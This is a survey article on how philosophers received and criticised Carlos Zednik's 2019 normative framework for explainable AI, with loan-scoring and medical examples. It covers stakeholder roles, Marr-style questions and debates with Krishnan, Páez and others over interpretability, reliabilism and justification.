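# Reception and critiques of Carlos Zednik's normative framework for explainable AI

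## What Zednik proposed in 2019

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on techniques that help people understand why an AI system behaves as it does or how it works. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning, where engineers choose a learning algorithm and data instead of writing a program's rules themselves. The algorithm then sets the system's parameters, which could number in the millions even in the neural networks of the 2010s. The resulting system may work very well, yet its engineers may be unable to say why it produced a given output, even though they can inspect every parameter. Writers on the subject call such a system a black box.

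By 2019, XAI researchers had many techniques for analysing black boxes, but Carlos Zednik (2019) argued in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that they lacked a standard for judging when a technique had explained anything. He proposed a "normative framework", an account of what a good explanation ought to achieve. Its user first settles who needs the explanation and what question that person needs answered, then judges a technique by whether it can answer that question. According to his Eindhoven University of Technology staff page, *Carlos Zednik*, he is a philosopher of cognitive science by training, with a doctorate from Indiana University on the foundations of that field. He took his levels of explanation from cognitive science.

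The paper exists in three versions, and citations date it to either 2019 or 2021. Zednik first posted it as a preprint in March 2019, with the subtitle "A General-Purpose Recipe for Explainable Artificial Intelligence". That version closes with a four-step recipe: identify the people to whom the system should become transparent, identify the questions they are likely to ask, work out what kind of fact would answer those questions, and choose a technique that can find such facts. In a revised preprint, he dropped the recipe and adopted the present subtitle, "A Normative Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence". The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published the article online on 20 December 2019 and in print in its June 2021 issue.

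Some of Zednik's rewording matters for the later debate. In the first preprint he mostly described the explanations that people are likely to want, but in the revised one he wrote of explanations they *should* seek, given their roles. He made this test explicit in the journal abstract, where he wrote that answers should "allow these stakeholders to perform their roles". In the abstract of the revised preprint, he presented the framework as modelled on David Marr's account of explanation, but in the journal abstract he mentioned only "accounts of explanation in cognitive science". Marr's term "levels of analysis" is still among the keywords.

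### Opacity is relative to a person

Zednik started from a definition that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it at t. Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, which holds when X's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computation is too fast and too complex for anyone to check. But he said little about what makes an element relevant, except that it depends on the kind of process. His one example is a mathematical proof, where one reader may regard a step as part of the justification and another may find it too trivial to keep.

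Since a single unknown relevant element makes a system opaque, the definition depends almost entirely on what "relevant" means. In the preprints, Zednik applied the definition to systems rather than processes and explained the term. An element might be a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary change of state. It is epistemically relevant if the person can cite it to explain some other element or the system's output. His wording in the first preprint also requires that the person know the element, but he can hardly have meant this strictly, since nobody could then be ignorant of a relevant element. He deliberately left "explain" broad. Someone can explain why the eight-ball moved by citing the ball that struck it, by giving its motion as a function of the other ball's motion, or by saying that the player wanted to win.

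It follows that no system is opaque in itself. A neural network may be opaque to an engineer who has every connection weight on file, because the weights do not help to predict or correct its behaviour, while a bank clerk who has never heard of connection weights may know everything about it that the job requires. In the revised preprint, Zednik concluded that it may be better to speak of "many Black Box Problems" than of one.

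### Six roles and four questions

To sort out who needs to know what, Zednik borrowed a list of roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper by researchers at IBM and Cardiff University. His running example, a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone, is one of the paper's scenarios. *Operators*, such as bank tellers, enter data and receive the output. *Executors* make decisions informed by that output; here they are the back-office staff who grant or refuse the loan. The applicant is the *decision-subject*, and earlier applicants whose records went into the training data are *data-subjects*. *Creators* build and maintain the system, and *examiners*, such as financial regulators, audit or investigate it. Tomsett and colleagues stressed that the roles can overlap. A driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject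 at once.

Any of these people can fail at their task for lack of knowledge. A teller who does not know to enter the date of birth with the year first will get a meaningless score, and an executor who does not know that 0.794 means high risk cannot decide on the loan. Zednik used such cases to argue against John Zerilli and colleagues, who had denied that opacity stops anyone except creators from doing their part. Others, including Maya Krishnan, have disputed the need for interpretability on different grounds.

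Zednik based his general account of the knowledge each role requires on the work of Marr, a vision scientist whose 1982 book distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing device. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) summarizes the top level as an abstract specification of the problem and the goal, the middle level as representation and algorithm, and the bottom level as the physical hardware. Zednik drew four questions from these levels. The top level concerns *what* the system is doing and *why*, the middle level *how* it does it, and the bottom level *where* this happens. He did not think it a great leap to apply the scheme to software as well as brains, since Marr himself had used a supermarket cash register as an illustration. In that example, cashiers correspond to operators, customers to decision-subjects and tax auditors to examiners, and only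 data-subjects have no counterpart.

"Why" has a technical sense here. A what-question concerns the transition function *f*, which maps the system's input states to output states. In the loan system, *f* maps values of variables such as INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS to a value of RISK, and saying which value results from each combination answers the what-question. A why-question also concerns *f′*, the regularity in the environment that connects people's real incomes, ages and addresses with the real risk of lending to them. To answer the why-question, one must identify *f′* and show that *f* tracks it.

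Zednik called this relation between *f* and *f′* a correspondence, following the philosopher Oron Shagrir. One can write it out in notation that he did not use. Let *r* take each state of the system to the feature of the world that it represents. Then *f* tracks *f′* to the extent that, for input states *s*,

*r*(*f*(*s*)) = *f′*(*r*(*s*)).

On the left, one runs the system and interprets its output. On the right, one starts with what the input means and follows the regularity in the world. If the two results agree at least approximately, the system's behaviour makes sense in that environment.

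A well-known and probably apocryphal story shows why answering one of the two questions can leave the other unanswered. A neural network learns to classify photographs of tanks correctly as friendly or enemy. But the friendly tanks all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network tracks a correlation between allegiance and weather. Someone who checks only *f* on those photographs will find no fault. Zednik allowed the relevant environment to be either the one in which the system learned or the one in which people deploy it. The difference matters here because the correlation held in the photographs but would fail on a battlefield. The story also supports his remark, contrary to the black box metaphor, that for several stakeholders making a system transparent is a matter of "looking out" at its environment and does not require looking inside it.

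In the bank example, the teller asks a what-question: which inputs to enter, in what format, and which output to pass on. The executor already has the output, 0.794, and has to interpret it as a sign of serious financial risk. Zednik counted this as a why-question because the interpretation links a state of the system to a fact about a customer. This is an unusual use of "why", but it follows from his definition. The rejected applicant also asks a why-question, which can be suitably answered by citing factors such as a low income. The regulator asks one too, to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk.

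Zednik gave two reasons why the applicant should get an answer to this question and not to the others. The first was the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. In the first preprint he wrote that its right to explanation allows people to learn which factors contributed to a decision; in the revised one he wrote only that it "may", and acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether the right exists. The second was that applicants own their personal data, while the provider owns the structures and processes it uses to handle them. This is a reason to withhold some information, but it does not show that the rest will serve the applicant's purposes. Tomsett and colleagues had noted that an applicant may want to know how to obtain a lower risk score, which a list of contributing factors may not reveal.

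Finally, engineers ask how-questions and where-questions. How-questions concern the program the system is running, meaning the intermediate states and transitions that lead from input to output. Individual weights seldom provide a useful answer. In the revised preprint, Zednik imagined that the loan system had formed its own categories, including one roughly matching "foolhardy", to which it assigned an applicant who had once lost money in a Ponzi scheme. An engineer who discovers this category can act on that finding. Where-questions concern hardware, which matters when a company uses specialised chips or when investigators need to recover data from a self-driving car after a fatal crash. Other stakeholders occasionally ask where-questions too, such as which country a firm stores their data in.

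### Judging the techniques of 2018

Zednik then applied the framework to three techniques, using then-new research, so his verdicts reflect the field at that time.

Input heatmaps mark the parts of an input that contributed most to an output. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from a network's final classification and works backwards, calculating each unit's responsibility for the activity in the next layer, until every pixel has a score. Zednik thought heatmaps were good for answering detailed what-questions. If the risk score looks wrong, an operator can check the inputs with high responsibility first, perhaps a badly formatted date of birth, and leave a misspelt surname for later. A hacker can use the same information to construct inputs that fool the system. Heatmaps can also help with why-questions if the viewer recognises what the highlighted pixels show. When a network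 reads a handwritten 2 and the highlighted pixels look like a 2, a viewer can see that the network is responding to the digit. In the tank story, the pixels would presumably have looked like clouds. But machine learning is prized for finding subtle patterns that people do not recognise. Zednik's fallback was to approximate *f* with something simpler, as the technique LIME does with a linear model. Such an approximation holds only for a limited range of inputs and, as he added in the revised preprint, may misrepresent the system.

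The second technique identifies feature detectors, which help answer how-questions. Zednik set three conditions for calling part of a network a feature detector: it responds reliably when the feature is present, no other part is similarly sensitive to the feature, and it makes a significant difference to the output. His example was a study by David Bau and colleagues of networks that generate photorealistic pictures, including pictures of churches. They found groups of units associated with trees. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures, and activating them added trees, with no loss of image quality. They also removed unwanted visual artefacts in the same way, which is the kind of repair that creators want to make. This is the strongest of Zednik's three cases because the researchers confirmed their explanation by intervening. However, a network may distribute the detection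 of a feature over a whole layer, leaving no small group of units to find.

Diagnostic classifiers can handle that situation. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading from left to right. A network could use a recursive strategy, working out each bracket as it closes, so that after the 3 it should hold −1, the value of 2 − 3. Or it could use a cumulative strategy, keeping a running total and flipping signs as needed, which gives 5 − 2 + 3, or 6, at the same point. Both strategies give a final answer of −1, so to tell them apart, the researchers trained a second network, the diagnostic classifier, to read the first one's internal activity and compared its output with the values each strategy predicts. The cumulative strategy fitted better. The method's weaknesses, according to Zednik, are that investigators must already have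 some idea of which programs the network might be running, and that it is unclear how they could use the classifier's output to change the network's behaviour.

Overall, Zednik judged in the preprints that XAI seemed well equipped to answer the questions stakeholders were most likely to ask. He was more critical in Umeå University's announcement for an October 2023 talk, *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (2023), where he argued that explanations in XAI appear deficient by the standards of cognitive science because they do not centre on models of the processes behind a system's behaviour.

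### What he set aside

Zednik limited his proposal in ways that critics have challenged. In a footnote to the first preprint, he distinguished research on making a finished system transparent *post hoc* from research on changing the method of machine learning so that the system never becomes opaque. He considered only the first, so the framework gives no guidance on when a bank should build a simple model instead of continuing to try to explain a complicated one.

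Zednik also set aside differences between people in the same role. In the recipe he had mentioned that agents probably differ in background knowledge and expertise. In the revised preprint he granted that training, knowledge and preferences affect how receptive a person is to an explanation. He called such differences "undeniably interesting and relevant" but said he would consider only those that arise from roles. His framework therefore treats two rejected applicants as asking the same question and needing the same kind of answer, even if one is a statistician. Other philosophers have since argued that roles alone do not determine what people need to know.

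All three techniques work best when people can match what they find inside a system, or in its inputs, to something familiar, such as a tree, a digit or an arithmetical strategy. Zednik expected that people would often be unable to do this, which is his largest concession. He again looked to cognitive science, where many researchers no longer assume that they must describe neural processes in terms of what those processes represent. They use mathematical idealisations and reduce the number of dimensions instead, and can still describe, predict and intervene. He wondered whether XAI might do the same.

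Zednik recognised that this would suit engineers better than loan applicants. Laypeople don't need to know how visual perception works, but it matters that they know why a bank turned them down. He suggested that society might have to rely on experts, as it does in science, and that an expert witness's testimony in court could protect a person's rights even when that person "cannot him or herself come to know the relevant facts". On the definition of opacity he took from Humphreys, the system would still be opaque to the applicant, who would have to trust the expert's understanding of it.

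## Krishnan's argument that interpretability is the wrong problem

Zednik assumed that black boxes pose a problem and asked what would count as solving it. Maya Krishnan questioned that assumption in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Her stated target was the "widespread agreement" that a black box problem exists and is important, and she did not present the paper as a reply to Zednik. Both papers appeared in the same journal. The PhilPapers index listed Krishnan's in August 2019, four months before Zednik's went online.

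Krishnan's first complaint is that the key terms lack a precise meaning. People call an algorithm interpretable if its users can understand it, but "understand" is also unclear. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, explains that the thing to be understood might be the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Someone can understand one of these without understanding the others. The path that an input takes through a neural network may have no bearing on whether the output is right, just as describing how their neurons fired would not help a person explain why they gave an answer. Krishnan argued that without a settled definition of interpretability, nobody can tell whether a given technical feature of a model amounts to it. Zednik's four questions partly address this complaint, since they specify what a particular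 person needs to know. His why-question, for instance, concerns the match between the system and the world, not the causal path inside the network.

The rest of Krishnan's argument would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition of interpretability. She argued that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified belief or non-discrimination, and that they can often achieve those ends without interpreting an algorithm. Calling the lack of interpretability *the* problem therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem and discourages people from looking for other solutions. Krishnan recommended discussing the ends themselves where possible.

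Krishnan's argument is more modest than her title suggests. She wrote that she had not made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) remarked in *What is Interpretability?* that the existence of other solutions does not make defining interpretability pointless. Her advice to start from the ends is also easy to accept without her scepticism. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medical machine learning as a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: ensuring that a model works beyond its training data, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

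### Three ends and their substitutes

The argument's strength depends on how well the substitutes work. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, examined Krishnan's treatment of each goal in a chapter on four sets of arguments against the need for explanation.

The first end is justification. Krishnan appealed to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. If reliabilism is right, a bank is justified in believing a risk score if the system has proved accurate, and the bank can measure accuracy without interpreting the system. Krishnan did not need to prove reliabilism to argue that anyone who demands interpretability for the sake of justification has assumed that a well-respected theory is false.

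Buijsman answered that a generally accurate system can still be wrong in a particular case, most likely an unusual one. He expected Krishnan to point out that software can flag unusual cases without explaining the model. But such software cannot tell which of those cases the model has handled sensibly and which it has got badly wrong, whereas someone who knew the subject and how the model reached its output perhaps could. He admitted that this is partly an empirical matter, since people may be no better at spotting mistakes when they have an explanation. Until someone shows that they are better, his objection establishes only that explanations might reveal mistakes in individual cases that accuracy figures cannot.

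Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who also rely on reliabilism, made a stronger claim than Krishnan's, that explanatory tools can't make a black box transparent at all. Someone who looks at a heatmap has to trust that it represents the model correctly. To justify that trust, they would need the tool itself to be transparent, which raises the same question about the tool. Buijsman replied that a tool's workings may be well understood even if its faithfulness to the model is in doubt, and that some tools are faithful in the limited information they give. A heatmap correctly shows which areas mattered, though not why. The regress therefore doesn't arise for every tool, although a tool that avoids it may explain little. Durán continues to defend the reliabilist alternative, most recently in *Beyond Transparency* (2026).

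The second end is preventing discrimination. Krishnan argued that investigators can mostly do this by examining a system's outcomes and training data, with the help of fairness measures and perhaps synthetic datasets. She called interpretability "one tool among many which may prove useful against discrimination". Buijsman thought this a fair conclusion, adding only that nobody can guarantee that the other tools will catch every problem, so there may also be practical reasons to want transparency.

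The third is combining an algorithm's output with other evidence, especially when the two disagree. Krishnan proposed finding out which indicators each source relies on. If a loan officer and the algorithm reach the same verdict from different indicators, they are independent sources, and their agreement should raise confidence in the verdict. If they use the same indicators, their agreement suggests instead that the officer is processing the information well. Investigators can identify the algorithm's indicators by studying its training data and testing what it responds to, without following the steps of its computation.

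Buijsman's criticism is most effective here. Suppose the officer and the system both use income and existing debts, but the officer rates a borrower as safe and the system rates the same borrower as risky. A list of indicators can't show which of them weighed the facts badly. When two people disagree like this, they ask each other for reasons. Agreement between the officer and the system is no more reliable, because they may share a bias.

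Krishnan herself mentioned two other goals that might require interpretability: making causal discoveries in science, and winning the acceptance of a public that may refuse to live with opaque systems even when it would be justified in believing them. Buijsman added contesting decisions, accountability, control and debugging. He did not claim to have shown that explanations are necessary for any of these goals. He concluded that the case against explanations falls short, and that how much explanation to require depends on the stakes and on how well people can detect mistakes without it.

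### Testing the argument on the loan system

The regulator in Zednik's loan example, who is checking for bias against foreign-born applicants, can begin by comparing refusal rates. Suppose the bank refuses 30 per cent of foreign-born applicants and 15 per cent of everyone else. The gap might be due to place of birth or to a difference in incomes. To separate the two, she can enter the same application twice, changing only the place of birth, and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the system may still be using home address as a stand-in for place of birth, so she will also have to vary the address and check whether it is connected with repayment among otherwise similar people. Krishnan allowed tests like these, which show which features a classifier tracks, so her argument largely succeeds for this regulator.

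Such comparisons are limited because refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the bank's records will not show how many refusals were mistakes. Narayanan (2026), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that investigators must look at the organisation that uses it. This argument supports caution about relying on group statistics, but it does not support looking inside the network instead.

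The rejected applicant, by contrast, needs to know what made the difference in her own case, which she can't learn from comparisons between groups. She may learn that the bank refuses foreign-born and native-born applicants at the same rate and still not know whether a clerk mistyped her date of birth, or whether paying off a debt would help next time. The bank might be able to find out by running her application again with the date corrected or the debt removed. That would explain the decision without examining any of the steps by which the network reached it. Zednik would count the result as an answer to a stakeholder's question, and so as part of explainable AI, while Krishnan could count it as one of her substitutes. To that extent they agree about what the applicant should get and disagree about what to call an interpretation.

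Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. Such a history might matter because it indicates responsible use of credit, or merely because it goes with being affluent, which is arguably a less fair basis. Running the application again would not show which reason applies. The bank would have to examine how loan history, wealth and repayment are related among its customers. That question is about the world outside the system, so it is close to Zednik's why-question.

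### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues had earlier objected that demands for transparency apply a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer can't observe the brain processes that led her to refuse someone, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be her actual reasons. People still accept an account of what she believed and what she was trying to achieve. Zerilli and colleagues thought it unreasonable to demand a description of a machine's inner workings when nobody demands the equivalent from her. They did not oppose explanation itself, and in a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that XAI is broadly right to favor interpretable explanations over complete ones.

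Alex London made a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Such treatments are justified by evidence that they work, and London thought the same should be true of algorithms. Buijsman objected that a diagnostic algorithm, unlike a drug, makes or supports a decision. Doctors can explain why they chose a drug even when they don't know how it works, because they can point to evidence that it helped patients with similar symptoms, ideally in randomised trials.

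The same distinction weakens the double-standard argument. Applicants already expect reasons from loan officers, so under equal treatment the bank would still have to give reasons, but not describe the network's internal workings. Machines should arguably also meet a higher standard, because a flaw in one system can affect every application it processes, while one officer's prejudice affects only her own cases. Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, have argued for holding automated systems to a higher standard of transparency than people.

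Zednik replied in a footnote that those who deny that opacity does harm overlook the variety of stakeholders. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that opacity hampers only creators. It is weaker against Krishnan, who could accept every role on Zednik's list and still ask whether people in that role need an interpretation. Often they don't. The teller who doesn't know how to enter a date needs an instruction manual, and the executor who doesn't know what 0.794 means needs a table showing how often people with that score fail to repay. Zednik's best case against her is the engineer who wants to repair a network by finding and switching off the units responsible for a fault, because that task involves knowing what the parts do. Even then, the engineer might retrain the network on better data instead. To answer Krishnan, Zednik would have to show that some stakeholders have needs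 that only an interpretation can meet, which the number of stakeholders does not establish.

### Outcomes and justifications

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of asking for explanations. She doubts that anyone can reliably identify what made the difference to a complex system's decisions, and she thinks asking such a system for its reasons is misguided, like asking a cloud why it rained. She thinks a system that consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility calls for a response, however it reached its decisions. She admits that it is unclear how well this approach would protect individual autonomy, which for her includes a person's ability to learn what they can change before applying again. This is a serious gap, because the rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change.

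Judging outcomes also requires a standard. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues grant that calls for explainability may be misplaced when they focus on how inscrutable models are. But they distinguish epistemic from moral justification, since a score can be accurate even when it isn't right to act on it.

In *Justifiability and AI* (13 April 2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu focus on moral justification and argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants the transfusion service to test him for an infection he may have. His motive explains his action but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone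 else at risk.

Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc tools are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. LIME would report different factors for one applicant, Steve, than for another, Stacey, because its linear approximation can match a curve at one point but not everywhere. They regard the result as a rationalisation. They say the subject of a decision is owed a justification, which people should supply by moral reasoning instead of leaving it to software. They compare this to the work of an appeal judge, who assesses whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what the trial judge was thinking.

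Scott Robbins argued that anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable could program them in, which would make machine learning unnecessary wherever people can recognise good reasons. Babic and colleagues avoid this conclusion by replying that a law school may know it should consider only grades and test scores without knowing how best to combine them. Buijsman had rejected the same argument on the ground that people can recognise good driving without being able to write down the rules for it.

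Babic and colleagues' main example is a queue for kidneys. To justify a patient's place, one would consider how much he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he may live afterwards, and might rule out any use of race whatever the consequences. They imagine a hundred patients, of whom fifty are Black, young and otherwise healthy, and fifty are White, older and in poor health. The algorithm gives the White patients the first fifty places. Babic and colleagues find this hard to justify, but they allow that one could try to defend it if the places had been drawn by lot. The list would look the same either way, so someone has to know at least whether the places were drawn by lot to tell whether that defence is available.

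The appeal court analogy has a similar weakness. A trial judge writes an opinion, whereas the loan system produces only a number, and the bank has to supply the reasons. Suppose the bank tells a foreign-born applicant that her income is too low. Even though that may be a good reason to refuse a loan, she has been wronged if the system would have approved her with the same income and a different place of birth. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal judge should take notice if the trial judge took a bribe, so they do not think the cause of a decision is always irrelevant. The bank's justification is good only if the reason it gives contributed to the refusal, and someone must at least test what the system responded to in order to establish that.

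## Páez's pragmatic account and what counts as an explanation

If the reason a bank gives for a refusal must have contributed to it, the bank's explanation has to be true of the system that made the decision. Many XAI techniques provide only a simplified model that behaves roughly like the original. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Andrés Páez argued that such models can still give people the understanding they need. He does not cite Zednik, but he also starts from stakeholders.

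### Understanding from models that are not quite true

Páez thought the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to someone, so researchers need an account of understanding before they can tell whether a technique has worked. He thought traditional accounts of explanation would not help them. Philosophers of science usually treat explanation as factive, meaning it must consist of true statements. Otherwise the phlogiston theory would count as an explanation of burning. Páez argued that nobody can meet this condition for an opaque model, because a neural network may contain millions of interdependent values, its training involves randomness, and people cannot trace a given success or failure to a specific path through its hidden layers.

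Understanding may not require complete accuracy. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, which helps passengers understand the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. Páez called such representations "true enough", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and agreed with her that what is true enough for one purpose may not be for another.

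In XAI, the counterpart of the subway map is a surrogate, a simpler model such as a small decision tree that approximates the original. Páez required that it fit the original closely, that users know where it fails, and that the intended users can understand it. Testing the last requirement takes experiments, and he found few. In one experiment on credit scoring, 51 graduate business students answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or rules. Páez thought the formats were too simple and the participants too alike for the result to settle much.

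He also argued that people need a surrogate to understand even a single decision. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the earth is warming. But he does not *understand* why if he cannot say what would happen if all human activity ceased, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering such questions takes some grasp of the whole climate system. Páez argued that, similarly, understanding one decision takes some grasp of the whole model, and only a surrogate can provide this for an opaque model. Techniques like LIME, which measure how the output changes when an input is changed, supply only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base". A user who relies on them can't tell whether the patterns will hold when the population changes.

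The last step of this argument is doubtful. Engineers usually make a surrogate tree by running many inputs through the network and training the tree on the results. The tree is therefore also based on inputs and outputs, and its branches need not match anything inside the network. The tree covers more cases than a few altered inputs do, and it provides a general rule, but these are differences of degree.

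Zednik's position is similar to Páez's in practice but stricter in principle. He asked that stakeholders *know* the relevant elements of a system, and people can know only what is true. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* he nevertheless accepted LIME and a related technique, LORE, which approximates part of a system's behaviour with a set of decision rules. He saw such techniques as a fallback that risked misrepresenting the system, while Páez considered them the best available route to understanding.

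Suppose that a surrogate tree for the loan system gives the same verdict as the network on 95 of every 100 applications. A regulator can use the tree to learn which factors generally matter and where to investigate further. But an applicant among the other five would get an account of a decision that the network did not make, and even among the 95 the tree may reach the network's verdict by a different route. So a refused applicant can't rely on the tree to learn why the network refused her. Páez can accept this, since he made adequacy depend on purpose. Opacity alone, then, doesn't justify relaxing factivity, because some purposes still require the truth about a particular case.

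### Were neural networks ever unexplainable?

Erasmus and colleagues rejected Páez's premise. They argued that four standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. A deductive-nomological explanation deduces an event from laws and particular facts. An inductive-statistical explanation instead uses a statistical law that makes the event probable. A causal-mechanical explanation cites the causal processes and interactions that led to the event, and a new mechanist explanation describes the parts of a mechanism and what they do.

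Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. To explain one classification deductively, an engineer lists every weight and connection, along with the numbers that encode the image, and derives the output from them. Hardly anyone could follow the result, but Erasmus and colleagues still count it as an explanation. They argue that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being one. If a result *x* follows from a law *L* and facts *E*, and a long list of more detailed laws *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ together entails *L*, then *x* also follows from the list and *E*, even though the deduction is harder to read.

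Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may be *local*, covering only some of the cases. If a network has learned to output |*x*|, the absolute value of its input, then "it returns *x*" is a local explanation that holds for positive inputs. The new explanation may also be *approximate*, replacing the network's function *f* with a simpler *g* whose outputs are close to those of *f*. However, a decision tree used as *g* tends to be very large if it closely imitates a useful network.

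Erasmus and colleagues credit Zednik with a pragmatic account of opacity, but say that neither he nor the other philosophers they discuss, including Páez, gives an explicit account of interpretability. Later they classify his examples of heatmaps and feature detectors as local and approximate interpretations. Their remark about interpretability is accurate but hardly an objection, since Zednik set out to say what makes a system transparent to a given person and did not need a theory of interpretability to do that. He even agreed with much of their theory, writing that many kinds of explanation of the same system are equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone. Erasmus and colleagues admit that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding what makes an explanation understandable. Zednik's questions help with that decision because they specify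 what a person in a given role is trying to find out.

The dispute with Páez is more substantial. In a later book chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he replied that Erasmus and colleagues' thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or not, and false if it means a true account that someone can give. His best argument is that a list of one network's weights is not a law of the kind the deductive account needs, because Carl Hempel, who developed that account, required laws to be general and ruled out mere conjunctions of particular facts. Páez also pointed out that they use the statistical account to explain a model's overall accuracy, whereas Hempel meant it to explain individual events.

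Páez's other main argument fails. He claimed that nobody can verify the values in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights would perform equally well. This means the training data may not determine a single setting, but an engineer can still open the file and read the setting the network has, and Zednik noted that developers typically have these values. A true account of how the network computed an output is therefore available, at least to the network's owner, even if it doesn't satisfy Hempel's definition. This supports Erasmus and colleagues on the main point. It also changes the case for surrogates, which people need because the true account is too long for them to take in, not because it is unavailable.

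### Explanations for a purpose

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, accept that what counts as a good explanation depends on the audience, and try to say exactly how. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for a certain purpose. That purpose depends on the conversation in which someone claims that the system is or isn't explainable. For example, a man can truthfully say that he understands his fridge when he means that he can keep food fresh in it, and truthfully say that he doesn't understand it when it breaks down.

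Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within twelve months. The model was 88 per cent accurate on new data, some of it from a second hospital. It is a linear function of only nine features, including the patient's age and activity in particular brain areas, and its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is interpretable for neuroscientists, who can easily compare its correlations with earlier findings.

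Physicians deciding whether to adopt the model for a different population are worse off, because it relies partly on activity in a brain network that depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty also affect, and nobody knows whether such differences would make its predictions less accurate. If a physician already using the model gets a blood test that also suggests recovery, she needs to know whether the test and the model are picking up the same biological process, because if they are, their agreement adds little. In both cases the physicians can see everything in the model but lack knowledge of the world, which neither a surrogate nor a full list of weights would supply. The first case also fits Zednik's why-question well, because it concerns whether a regularity the system has learned also holds in the new population.

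Nyrup and Robinson name Zednik as a predecessor and contrast their approach with his. They say he starts from the interests of the audience or of a generic role, while they start from what the people discussing the system think the audience *should* be able to do. This is fairer to Zednik's first preprint than to his later versions, where he wrote of the explanations that stakeholders should seek. But the approaches still differ when people disagree about what an explanation is for. A bank might think a rejected applicant needs only enough information to reapply, while a consumer group might think she should be able to challenge the decision. Zednik's label "decision-subject" doesn't settle which of them is right. Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, both would at least have to state the purpose they have in mind.

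The definition is also very permissive, because it doesn't require an explanation to be true. If the only purpose were to help a patient's relatives tell a coherent story about his illness, and they believed in astrology, then the position of the stars could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that accuracy is nearly always among the purposes, and that giving relatives nothing but a coherent story would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative.

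### Testing whether someone understands

In his later chapter, Páez treats successful use of a system as the mark of understanding it. On this view, a person who understands a system can say what would happen if the inputs were different, and can perhaps repair, improve or game it, so researchers can test for understanding. He cites Zednik once, with approval, for the point that stakeholders' requirements determine how complex a surrogate should be. He also now describes a surrogate as similar to its original in function, which suits models trained on inputs and outputs better than his earlier position did.

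The experiments Páez reports are discouraging for several techniques. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Zednik used as his example, and found that the maps gave them very limited help in predicting how a network would classify new images. This counts against Zednik's view that heatmaps are good for answering what-questions, since people who had learned much about what the network does should have predicted better. The maps may still help an operator with the narrower task of finding a mistyped date.

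Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. Participants who saw only counterfactuals, statements of what would have changed the system's advice, did no better than participants who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided a case, but no better at predicting the advice in new cases. Páez uses this study to argue for surrogates, which state general rules. It supports him only in part, because someone who grasps the whole model should be able to predict its advice in new cases. User studies like this one are uncommon. According to a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one.

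Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, divide understanding into six groups of abilities: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining how the system produces them, and designing such a system. The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but someone can have one of them without having all the earlier ones. For example, an engineer may be able to explain how a hiring system ranked a candidate but not know enough about the job to assess the ranking.

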